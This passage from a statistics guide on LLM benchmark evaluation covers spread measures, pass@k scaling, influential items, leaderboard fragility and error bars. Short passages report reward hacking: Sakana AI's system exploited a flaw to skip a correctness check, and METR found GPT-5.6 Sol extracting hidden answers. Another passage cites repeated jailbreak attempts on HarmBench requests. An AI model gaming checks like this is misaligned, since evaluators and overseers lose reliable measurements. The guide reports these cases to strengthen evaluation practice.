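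The quartiles, median and IQR of these differences are all 0, which a reader could take to mean that the models perform identically. Someone who used the IQR instead of the SD in the standard error formula would get a standard error of 0 and conclude that the 3-point gap, or any other gap, was certain.

The SD gives a usable answer. Write q_A and q_B for the shares of items on which only A or only B is correct. In Wang's formula, the variance of the differences is

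**q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²**

Here that is 0.07 − 0.0009 = 0.0691, and its square root is 0.263. Dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.0083, so the gap of 0.03 is about 3.6 standard errors. A simple check supports this. If the models were equally good, the 70 items on which they differ should split about evenly. A fair coin tossed 70 times splits 50 to 20 or more unevenly only about 0.04% of the time.

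Comparing the two accuracies without matching the items would have been much less sensitive. If both models were correct on 800 of the 930 tied items, their accuracies would be 85% and 82%. The standard error of the difference between two separate samples with those accuracies is 0.0166, so the same gap would be only 1.8 standard errors. The 930 ties make the matched comparison precise, and they also make the IQR 0.

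For two models of similar accuracy, the IQR of the per-item differences will almost always be 0, whether or not the gap between them is real. The IQR can be nonzero only if one model is alone correct on at least about a quarter of the items. If two models had the same accuracy p and their successes were unrelated, each would be alone correct on p(1 − p) of the items, which is never more than 25%. Real models' successes overlap more than that. In comparisons of over 100,000 pairs, Wang found that the variance of the differences is usually close to p(1 − p), half of what unrelated successes would give.

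### Success rates from repeated attempts

If each item's score is its success rate over several attempts, the IQR can also take values between 0 and 1. Its usefulness then depends on how the rates are distributed.

Success rates on individual questions often lie near 0 or 1. Wang pooled models of similar accuracy and calculated a success rate for each question. The data include about 1,000 answers to each question in the mathematics benchmark MATH500. The rates fitted a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which is high near 0 and 1 and low in between. Better models had more of their rates at the two ends. Very weak models usually had a single peak instead. For example, a model that guesses on four-option questions has a success rate of about 25% on each one.

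The table shows what this curve implies for a model's success rates if the number of attempts per item is very large.

| Mean success rate | SD | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | less than 0.01 |

The IQR no longer switches suddenly at 75%, but it is small above 90%. At a mean of 90%, it makes the model look reliable on nearly every item, although almost 8% of the items have a success rate below one half. With only five attempts per item, the IQR at that mean would be exactly 0, because the model would succeed on all five attempts for 79% of the items.

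### Why the hardest items decide results over many attempts

Items near a success rate of zero matter most when a model can keep trying. If a model succeeds on an item with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially in k. Yet earlier studies had found that the average over a benchmark improves far more slowly, along a power law in k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) set out to explain this difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

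The team reanalysed data from two of those studies. In one, the Pythia family of small open models attempted 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. In the other, researchers repeatedly tried to get Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B to comply with 159 harmful requests from a set called HarmBench. On each problem or request, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average fell slowly because a small share of items had success rates close to zero, and after many attempts these were almost the only ones left unsolved.

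If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected share of items still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every item had a success rate of 0.5, which gives the same mean, only 0.2% would be unsolved after 9 attempts. In the evenly spread case, about 99% of the items still unsolved after 99 attempts have success rates below 0.05. The quartiles are 0.25 and 0.75, and an item at the lower quartile has essentially no chance of still being unsolved after 99 attempts.

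Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. The share of items unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b) if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of items with success rate p behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero. The even spread is the case b = 1. Their theory also explained why Llama 3 8B was an exception. It complied with every harmful request within the permitted attempts, so it had no cluster of near-zero rates, and the attackers' average success rose faster than any power law.

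Those near-zero rates are hard to measure, because an item with no successes in 100 attempts might have a true rate of 0.5% or 0.0001%. The team therefore fit a curve to the distribution of success rates, taking into account the number of items whose rates were too low to measure. In tests on synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of ordinary regression.

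In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, a follow-up that shares several authors with the first paper, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that this fitting method puts too much weight on the hardest items. They fit the counts of successes and failures directly and make extra attempts at the hardest problems. Their forecasts, checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem, were at least as good as those of the earlier methods in every setting they tried. They note that distinguishing success rates of 0.25 and 0.75 provides almost no information about results over many attempts. Those rates are the two quartiles in the evenly spread case. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same link between near-zero success rates and the power law.

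The SD doesn't help much here either. Suppose the hardest tenth of a benchmark's items have success rates of 0.1, and a harder version lowers them to 0.001. The quartiles stay the same, the mean falls by one percentage point and the SD barely changes. But after 100 attempts, 9% of all items remain unsolved in the harder version, compared with almost none in the original. An evaluator who cares about repeated attempts should report how many items the model never solved and how many attempts it had.

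### When quartiles of success rates help

Quartiles describe success rates well when fewer than a quarter of the items score 0 and fewer than a quarter score 1. Both quartiles then lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the gap between them reflects differences in difficulty.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, report figures on how often this condition might hold. They put each question to more than twenty models in several equivalent wordings, so their rates reflect changes in wording rather than repeated runs. For the median model, the share of questions with some right and some wrong answers was 55% on TruthfulQA, 37% on MMLU, 20–24% on three benchmarks of mathematics and tool use, and 6% on SimpleQA. When that share is below half, either the questions always answered correctly or those always answered incorrectly make up more than a quarter of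 the total, so at least one quartile is exactly 0 or 1. Of these six benchmarks, TruthfulQA is the only one where both quartiles could fall between 0 and 1 for the median model.

Faghih and colleagues recommend reporting a model's accuracy alongside the share of questions it answers correctly in every wording and the share it answers correctly in at least one. These shares can distinguish models with similar means. On BFCL, a test of tool use, GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same mean, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when a model had to succeed on all five wordings and 6.8 points behind when it had to succeed on at least one. The two criteria ranked the models in opposite orders in about half of the 118 pairs whose means were within 2 points of each other.

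Unlike the IQR, the SD of success rates can be combined with the mean to give the probability that a model succeeds on both of two independent attempts at an item. If the item's success rate is A, both attempts succeed with probability A², and the average of A² over all items is the squared mean plus the squared SD. So if two models have the same mean, the one with the larger SD is more likely to succeed twice in a row and less likely to succeed at least once in two tries. For example, a model that always solves 70% of the items and never solves the rest has a mean of 0.7 and an SD of 0.46. Its chance of succeeding twice is 70%, as is its chance of succeeding at least once. A model with a 0.7 chance on every item has the same mean but an SD of 0, and it has a 49% chance of succeeding twice and a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.

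Counts at the two ends can also miss something. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, sorts its 25 tasks by how many of eight attempts succeeded. In one setting it reports these counts:

| Model | No successes | One to seven | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 |
| Grok | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Sol | 5 | 12 | 8 |

Gemini and Grok look almost the same, but two attempts at the same task both succeeded 24% of the time for Gemini and 16% for Grok. This difference comes from the 19 tasks in the middle column. Both quartiles for each of these models also fall in that column, so printing them would add information. For Opus, however, the lower quartile is 0, and for Sol the upper quartile is 1.

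Quartiles work better with scores that allow partial credit. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild existing programs and scores each attempt by the share of tests the new program passes. Fewer than 5% of runs pass more than 90% of the tests, so the scores don't cluster at the top. Its box plots, which show the median and quartiles, reveal that even the strongest models have median pass rates 15–20 points lower on C and C++ programs than on Go programs.

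### Recognising a misleading IQR of 0 in a table

Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries*, tested whether small models could reconstruct source code from compiled programs. Each model made ten attempts at each of 154 tasks. The paper gives no IQRs, but they follow from its other figures, because every one of its nine local models failed all ten attempts on more than three quarters of the tasks. This is how five of the nine would look in a table with a column for the IQR of the success rates:

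| Model | Mean success rate | IQR | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.36% | 0 | 28 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on Dart | 0.71% | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on Dart and Swift | 1.10% | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 3.90% | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.25% | 0 | 19 |

Without the last column, a reader could take the zeros to mean that all five models are very consistent, and would miss the paper's clearest result. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on Dart, the language of the test programs, lowered its mean success rate by 5.65 points. The fine-tuned model failed every attempt at 22 tasks that the original had solved at least once, and it solved no new ones. The p-value, corrected for 18 statistical tests, was 0.000018.

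Two warning signs are an IQR of 0 beside a mean that is neither 0 nor 1, and a column in which models with quite different means all have an IQR of 0. An IQR of 0 means that at least half the items share one score, and in a table of success rates that score is nearly always 0 or 1. Some scores of 0 may also come from the benchmark rather than the models. When Abualazm and colleagues ran the benchmark's own reference solutions, 12 of the 154 failed, and the original scoring script had given one task a zero without running it.

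Variance-based measures can mislead in the same way. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) measures how much a model's score on each example varies between differently worded prompts. An example that the model always gets wrong has a variance of 0, which makes a weak model look stable, so Sadrieh averages the variance only over examples that the model solves with at least one prompt.

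The same step makes the Qwen3-8B comparison readable, as long as the table keeps the number of solved tasks. The original model solved 28 tasks at least once and succeeded on 35% of its attempts at them. The version fine-tuned on Dart solved 6 and succeeded on 18% of its attempts at those. The two percentages describe different sets of tasks, so a reader who saw them without the counts would greatly underestimate how much the fine-tuning lowered performance.

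## Finding the items that drive the variance

A reader can't tell from the SD alone which items made it large. Finding those items takes a few minutes with the per-item scores. Deciding what to do about them takes longer, because a score far from the mean can come from a broken item or from one that works as intended.

### Leaving items out

1. Divide each item's squared distance from the mean by the sum of all the squared distances, and sort the items by this share.
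2. Remove the top item and recompute the mean and SD.
3. Remove whichever item is now farthest from the new mean, recompute, and continue until, say, 5% of the items are gone.
4. At each step, check whether the conclusion still holds.

If an item lies a distance d from the mean, removing it moves the mean by d/(n − 1) and lowers the sum of squares by d² × n/(n − 1). In the table of ten scores, item 5 has the largest share, 44%. Without it, the mean rises from 0.70 to 0.74 and the SD falls from 0.20 to 0.15. A short loop does this for any list of scores:

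```python
rest = np.array(scores, dtype=float)
for k in range(max_removed + 1):
    print(k, rest.mean(), rest.std(ddof=1))
    rest = np.delete(rest, np.argmax(abs(rest - rest.mean())))
```

The loop recomputes after every removal because outlying items can make one another harder to detect, an effect statisticians call *masking*. Suppose a coding agent spends $200 on two tasks, and on the other 98 it spends an average of $10 with an SD of $2.

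| Tasks removed | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13.80 | $26.81 |
| One $200 task | $11.92 | $19.20 |
| Both $200 tasks | $10.00 | $2.00 |

Removing either expensive task alone lowers the SD by $7.61. Removing both lowers it to $2, not the roughly $11.60 given by subtracting $7.61 twice.

The items to remove are different if the conclusion is about a mean. To test the claim that model A beats model B, an evaluator should sort the per-item differences and remove those most favourable to A. In the earlier comparison on 1,000 items, A alone was correct on 50 and B alone on 20. Removing 16 of A's 50 brings the lead below 1.96 standard errors, and removing 31 puts B ahead. With pass/fail scores, the number of removals needed to reverse a lead is the lead in items plus one, so an evaluator can calculate it without software. A one-percentage-point lead on a 500-item benchmark is five items,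 so removing six can reverse it.

### Searching for the most influential few

For a mean, sorting finds the most damaging set of items exactly. In a regression or a ranking model, each observation affects many estimates at once, and a certain answer would require trying every possible set. There are over a billion ways to drop four observations from 400, and at one second per analysis they would take more than 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed a shortcut:

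1. Give every observation a weight of 1, where a weight of 0 would mean dropping it.
2. Calculate how fast the result changes as each weight moves away from 1. For a mean m, this rate is (x − m)/n for an observation with value x.
3. Choose the observations, up to a set share such as 1%, whose removal should push the result furthest in the direction of interest.
4. Rerun the analysis once without them.

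Steps 2 and 3 are approximate, but the rerun is exact. If the conclusion changes, the analysis depends on those observations. If it doesn't, a different set might still change it.

The team applied the method to well-known economics studies. In a trial of small loans in Mexico, removing a single observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. In a study of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme, in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data changed the sign of some effects on health. Other results held even when 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

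A small standard error doesn't rule out this kind of fragility. If per-item differences follow a normal distribution, dropping the highest 1% lowers their mean by about 0.027 SDs, however many items there are. The standard error shrinks as items are added, reaching 0.01 SDs with 10,000 items. A mean difference of 0.025 SDs would then be 2.5 standard errors above zero, yet dropping the highest 1% of items would reverse its sign. Broderick and colleagues trace the fragility to the ratio of effect to noise, which here is the mean difference divided by the SD. It can occur in clean data with no gross outliers, and in a study of cash transfers they found that trimming outliers did not necessarily reduce it. They advise researchers to keep fragile results but to be more careful about applying them to somewhat different populations.

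Step 3 can fail when there is masking, because it adds up the effects of single removals. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compares several search methods on linear regressions. Only the method that removes one observation at a time and refits after each removal passed all the tests.

### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. It ranks them with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ and sets the probability that model i beats model j at 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the shortcut to differences between these strengths, starting with the most closely matched pairs, and refitted the ranking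 after removing each set of votes.

In a historical set of 57,477 votes, dropping two was enough to swap the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. The paper is inconsistent about which one led originally, but both dropped votes were losses for GPT-4-0125-preview, so removing them must have raised it above GPT-4-1106-preview. In one of these votes, a user asking about Python packages preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b, a much weaker model. In the other, a student who wanted ideas for C++ projects preferred Stripedhyena-nous-7b. Dropping three votes swapped the models in fifth and sixth place, Qwen1.5-72b-chat and Mistral Medium.

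The team ran the same check on other sets of comparisons:

| Comparisons | Judge | Dropped to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Human | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Human | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Human | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
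| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Human | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The human-judged Chatbot Arena ranking was much less sensitive to random losses. When the team dropped a random 1% of the votes (about 575), the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In a version of the ranking that treats models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, the team had to drop 29 votes to change the group in first place.

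Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. The size of the gaps between models probably matters at least as much. MT-bench compares only six models, and after the team removed every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. They recommend running the check before publishing a ranking, asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't separate the models, and improving the judgements.

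GPT-5.1 reviewed the two decisive votes and found the losing GPT-4 answer clearly better both times. That makes the votes unusual, but users are entitled to unusual preferences, and deleting the votes would only give the other model a fragile lead. It is more sensible to report that the two models tied.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the analysis to adding and reversing votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, their method changed the leader by dropping five votes or reversing three. A stricter test required the challenger's confidence interval to lie wholly above the other model's, and it took about 13 times as many changes on average across seven datasets. Their count for Webdev Arena was 179 dropped votes, ten times the earlier figure. Counts from both methods are upper bounds, because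 a smaller set of changes may be enough.

### Five reasons for an outlying score

Once an evaluator has a list of influential items, someone has to read them, along with the model's answers and the logs.

| Cause | What the evaluator finds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | A correct answer marked wrong, or the reverse | Correct the key and regrade every model, or exclude the item for all of them |
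| Crashed run | An error in the log that the model did not cause | Fix the setup and rerun |
| Fooled scorer | A high score without the work | Repair the scorer and regrade |
| Hard item | A sound question, a clean run and a low score | Keep it |
| Adversarial item | A sound question that someone chose because models fail it | Keep it and report its group separately |

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has documented errors in its answer key. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of its 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions by the research company FutureHouse, which found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's developers, later did its own checks and put the error rate at 18%. Ríos links the errors to the organisers' practice of looking for questions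 that leading models got wrong.

That selection can raise the share of questions with a wrong key. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models "fail" all of these and 20% of the sound questions. Failed questions then make up 24% of submissions (5% with a wrong key and 19% sound), so keeping only those raises the share with a wrong key from 5% to 21%.

Looking only at the items a model fails also mixes flawed items with sound ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming problems, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). One set of tests required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned. The other 56 problems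 had no such flaw, but an evaluator couldn't tell them apart from the 82 by their scores.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that when Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google's cloud service, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the containers that ran them, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The system stopped a container if it exceeded its recommended memory even for a moment. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut these errors from 5.8% to 2.1%.

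Dropping the crashed runs would have overstated the model's ability. If 600 of 1,000 attempts succeed and 58 crash, dropping the crashes raises the success rate from 60% to 63.7%. Yet when Anthropic raised the resource limit to three times the recommendation, the success rate did not change measurably, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Dropping crashes also changes the mix of tasks, since some tasks crash more often than others. Rerunning them avoids this, provided the new setup doesn't make the tasks easier. With no limit at all, the success rate was 6 points higher than under the strict limit, partly because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a certain amount of resources and setting the cut-off somewhat higher, at a level where scores stay the same within noise.

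In the third case, the Japanese company Sakana AI built an AI system to write faster code for graphics chips and announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations. A Twitter user examined some of the programs and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it skip the correctness check (Import AI, 2025). The company apologized and said it had since strengthened the evaluation code and was revising its results (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The median speed-up on the tasks that the system improved was 1.52, so a result above 50 would have topped any list sorted by squared distance. An evaluator who reported only the IQR would have had less reason to look at it.

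### Fixing the exclusion rule in advance

Hard items have to stay because removing items for their low scores makes the result meaningless. A model that solves 980 of 1,000 items reaches 100% if the evaluator removes the 20 it failed, and so does any other model if its failures are removed. A sound exclusion rule therefore uses causes that someone can check without knowing the score, such as a crashed container or an answer key that the literature contradicts. The rule also applies to every model and to items that the model passed.

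UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* sets out such a rule for its Inspect software. A wrong answer counts as incorrect, and so does one in the wrong format, because the model produced it. If the scoring code fails, the software records an error. If a second model grades the answers and its verdict is unreadable, the software leaves the item unscored. Neither errors nor unscored items count towards accuracy.

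In the policy's example, a run of four items produces one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict, and the accuracy is 1/2. An evaluator can also choose to score partial work when an error interrupts the model. If the third item had been interrupted and its partial work were wrong, the accuracy would be 1/3. Either choice is defensible, but an evaluator who chooses after seeing the results can pick whichever accuracy they prefer.

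The software also records how many items it scored and how many it couldn't. It counts them after averaging over repeated attempts, so the counts can miss unscored attempts. By default, an item with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt receives a score of 1 and counts as scored.

### Adversarial items and the population

An adversarial item has nothing wrong with it, so it needs neither repair nor exclusion. The question is how often such items should appear. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that a benchmark's prompts are generally not a random sample of the population of interest, and that this population depends on the use case. The University of Sydney (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam as a test of what current AI cannot do. No ordinary user sends a model that mix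 of questions, so the mean score on them doesn't estimate the success rate an ordinary user would see.

Suppose a model's scores on ordinary items average 80 out of 100 with an SD of 5, and its scores on adversarial items average 10, also with an SD of 5. Both groups are normally distributed. The model stays the same, and only the share of adversarial items changes:

| Adversarial share | Mean | SD | IQR |
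|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 73.0 | 21.6 | 7.8 |
| 20% | 66.0 | 28.4 | 10.1 |
| 24% | 63.2 | 30.3 | 13.3 |
| 26% | 61.8 | 31.1 | 63.2 |
| 30% | 59.0 | 32.5 | 67.0 |
| 40% | 52.0 | 34.7 | 69.5 |

As the share of adversarial items grows from 20% to 30%, the IQR rises from about 10 to about 67, while the SD rises only from 28 to 32. The IQR jumps at its breakdown point of 25%, where the lower quartile moves from the ordinary items to the adversarial ones. A benchmark designer who added a few more adversarial items could multiply the IQR by almost seven without any change in the model.

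The SD is steadier than the IQR here but hardly more informative. If p is the adversarial share, the variance is 5² + p(1 − p) × 70², where 70 is the gap between the group means. When p is 20%, the variance is 25 + 784, so the gap accounts for 97% of it. Almost no items score near the mean of 66, though an SD of 28 suggests scores scattered widely around it.

Reporting the groups separately avoids both problems. Ordinary items have a mean of 80 and an SD of 5, and adversarial items have a mean of 10 and an SD of 5, at every share in the table. Readers who expect a share p of their own prompts to be adversarial can also calculate their mean as 80 − 70p, which is 78.6 for a service that expects 2%. The report should also give the number of items in each group, because a mean over a dozen adversarial items is a rough estimate. If many of those items are variations on one trick, the uncertainty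 is even larger, and clustered standard errors can account for this.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found that the mix of items matters on real benchmarks too. They divided 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into groups of related questions and removed questions from the over-represented groups. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. They consider a list of group scores too unwieldy for comparing benchmarks and propose a single number from 0 to 1, called Harmony, which is higher when performance is more even across the groups.

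Harmony may be useful for screening many benchmarks at once, but it doesn't replace the group scores. Its formula gives 0.39 for the two groups above at a 20% adversarial share and 0.66 at 30%. By this measure the mean is much more representative at 30%, although the model scores 80 on one group and 10 on the other in both cases.

If a designer chose items because a particular model failed them, the report should also name that model, because the selection can bias comparisons against it. Suppose models A and B each have a 50% chance on every question, and the designer keeps only the questions that A got wrong on one attempt. If those same attempts are used for scoring, A gets 0% and B gets about 50%. Fresh attempts would remove the bias in this simple case. But if A has weaknesses that B doesn't share, the selected questions will over-represent them, and the comparison will favour B even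 on fresh attempts.

### Can evaluators choose the result?

Anyone who can exclude items, or give them less weight, can influence the result. A case from June 2026 shows how large the effect can be. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats these attempts:

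| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, so it was not a neutral choice. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

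The objection is therefore correct about the danger, but METR's handling shows how to limit it. Its standard method already counted cheating as failure before this evaluation, so METR did not choose that default to suit this model. It also published all three estimates and said it considered none of them a robust measurement.

Honest evaluators can also bias a result by checking only the failures. If a model solved exactly the 362 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI did not audit, its score would be 72.4%. Excluding the 82 flawed problems would raise it to 86.6%, and part of that rise would be justified. But the audit could not find tests that wrongly accept bad solutions, because those problems look like successes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% are broken, and human reviewers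 judged that 9.4% had tests too weak to catch incomplete work. An evaluator should therefore also review a random sample of the items that the model passed, ideally with reviewers who don't know which model did well on which item.

Even careful reviewers disagree about which items to exclude. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. Excluding the first set would leave 531 tasks, and excluding the second would leave 482. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark rather than pick one of the lists and rescore its models.

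Evaluators still have discretion when they use a robust statistic instead of excluding items. In the example with 20% adversarial items, an evaluator who wanted the model to look consistent could report the IQR of 10 and leave out the SD of 28. Grouping items can be abused in the same way if the evaluator chooses the groups after seeing the scores, so the groups should be based on how the items were written or selected.

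The most useful safeguard is to publish the per-item scores, a list of the excluded items with a reason for each, and the main result with and without those items. If the models rank in the same order both ways, the exclusions didn't decide the ranking. If the order changes, readers can examine the items responsible and judge the reasons for excluding them.

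## Putting error bars on the mean

The mean score on the items an evaluator keeps still needs an error bar. The width of that error bar depends on the variance of the scores, even when they are skewed, and the variance can't be calculated from the IQR.

### Why the standard error depends on the variance

Suppose n independent items come from a population of items with mean μ and variance σ².

1. Write each score as μ + d, where d is its distance from the population mean. Over the whole population, d averages 0 and d² averages σ².
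2. The error of the sample mean is the sum of the n distances, divided by n.
3. Squaring this error gives n squares, such as d₁², and n(n − 1) products of two different distances, such as d₁d₂, all divided by n².
4. Because the items are independent, each product averages 0. Only the squares remain, so the squared error averages nσ²/n², or **σ²/n**.

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the mean, σ/√n. This formula doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. By the central limit theorem, if the variance is finite and there are enough items, the error of the mean is roughly normal even when the scores are not, so the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean.

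The normalised IQR (the IQR divided by 1.349) can replace σ if the scores are normal, but not if they are skewed, which is when the IQR looks most attractive.

### When 5% of tasks cost $50

Suppose 95% of an agent's tasks cost about $1, with an SD of $0.20, and the other 5% cost $50. The true mean is $3.45. Nearly all of the variance comes from the gap between the two groups, 0.05 × 0.95 × 49², or about 114, so the SD is $10.68. The IQR is only $0.29, because both quartiles fall among the cheap tasks. For a sample of 400 tasks whose mean happens to be exactly right, the two figures give these intervals:

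| Spread figure | Value | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD | $10.68 | $0.53 | $2.40 to $4.50 |
| IQR ÷ 1.349 | $0.21 | $0.01 | $3.43 to $3.47 |

The second interval, based on the IQR, is about 50 times too narrow. A sample of 400 contains 20 expensive tasks on average but could easily contain 16 or 24, and each one more or fewer changes the mean by about $0.12. The IQR-based interval contains the true mean only when the sample has exactly 20 expensive tasks, which happens about 9% of the time. The SD-based interval contains it about 94% of the time. If the expensive tasks cost $500 instead, the true standard error would be $5.44, but the IQR would stay the same.

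### When the SD fails too

The formula uses the population's SD, but an evaluator has only the sample's. With 20 tasks, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none is expensive. The table shows what the evaluator would report in that case, using the t interval, which is slightly wider than the usual one to allow for the small sample.

| Expensive tasks in the sample | Chance | Mean | 95% t interval |
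|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | $1.00 | $0.91 to $1.09 |
| 1 | 38% | $3.45 | −$1.68 to $8.58 |
| 2 | 19% | $5.90 | −$1.16 to $12.96 |

The narrowest interval misses the true mean, and the evaluator could not tell this from the 20 costs. Across repeated samples of 20 tasks, this "95%" interval contains the true mean about 64% of the time. With 100 tasks, coverage rises only to about 88%, even though a sample of that size almost always includes an expensive task.

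Knowing that the agent stops at a $50 spending cap helps, because the unknown is then the share of tasks that reach the cap. Seeing none in 20 tasks is compatible with a share of up to about 16%, by the Wilson method described below, so the mean cost could be anywhere from $1 to about $8.90. This wide range includes the true mean of $3.45. Without a cap or earlier data, 20 cheap tasks can't rule out a rare task, however expensive.

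### Choosing a method

Several methods produce an interval for a mean, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Situation | Method | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Graded or unbounded scores | t interval | A roughly normal error of the mean |
| Pass/fail scores | Wilson interval | Independent items |
| Several items from one source | Clustered standard error | Many independent sources |
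| Two models on the same items | Paired differences | Enough items on which the models differ |
| A statistic with no simple formula | Bootstrap | A sample that includes every important kind of item |
| Few items, or several layers of variation | Bayesian or mixed model | A model of roughly the right form |
| Very heavy tails | Median-of-means | Batches large enough to include the rare items |

A few lines of Python compute the t interval, the Wilson interval and the clustered standard error. Here `group` is an array that labels the source of each item, and `correct` is the number of right answers:

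```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import binomtest, t

x = np.array(scores, dtype=float)
n = len(x)
half_width = t.ppf(0.975, n - 1) * x.std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(n)
wilson = binomtest(correct, n).proportion_ci(0.95, "wilson")
sums = [(x[group == g] - x.mean()).sum() for g in np.unique(group)]
clustered_se = np.sqrt(np.square(sums).sum()) / n
```

### Miller's recipe and the t interval

Current practice largely follows Miller, who recommends calculating the standard error from the SD of the per-item scores and printing it in parentheses under the mean, along with the number of questions. Miller justifies this with the central limit theorem, applying it to any benchmark with many questions and finite variance. The number of questions needed depends on the scores. The $50 tasks have a finite variance, but 20 items are far too few to rely on the theorem.

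The same formula covers pass/fail and graded scores. For pass/fail scores with mean m, it reduces to √(m(1 − m)/n), but this shortcut overstates the standard error for graded scores. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 report also used the shortcut for fractional scores. For the ten graded answers with a mean of 0.70, the shortcut gives 0.145, more than twice the correct standard error of 0.063.

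With few items, the t interval replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier because the sample SD is uncertain. The multiplier is 2.26 for 10 items, 2.05 for 30 and 1.98 for 100. For the ten graded answers, this gives 0.70 ± 0.14 instead of 0.70 ± 0.12. The t interval is exact for normal scores and usually adequate for graded scores without long tails, but it doesn't correct for skew, as the $50 tasks show.

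### Bowyer and colleagues' challenge

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are unreliable on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Many demanding benchmarks are that small because expert-written items are expensive. MLE-bench, for example, has 75 machine-learning competitions.

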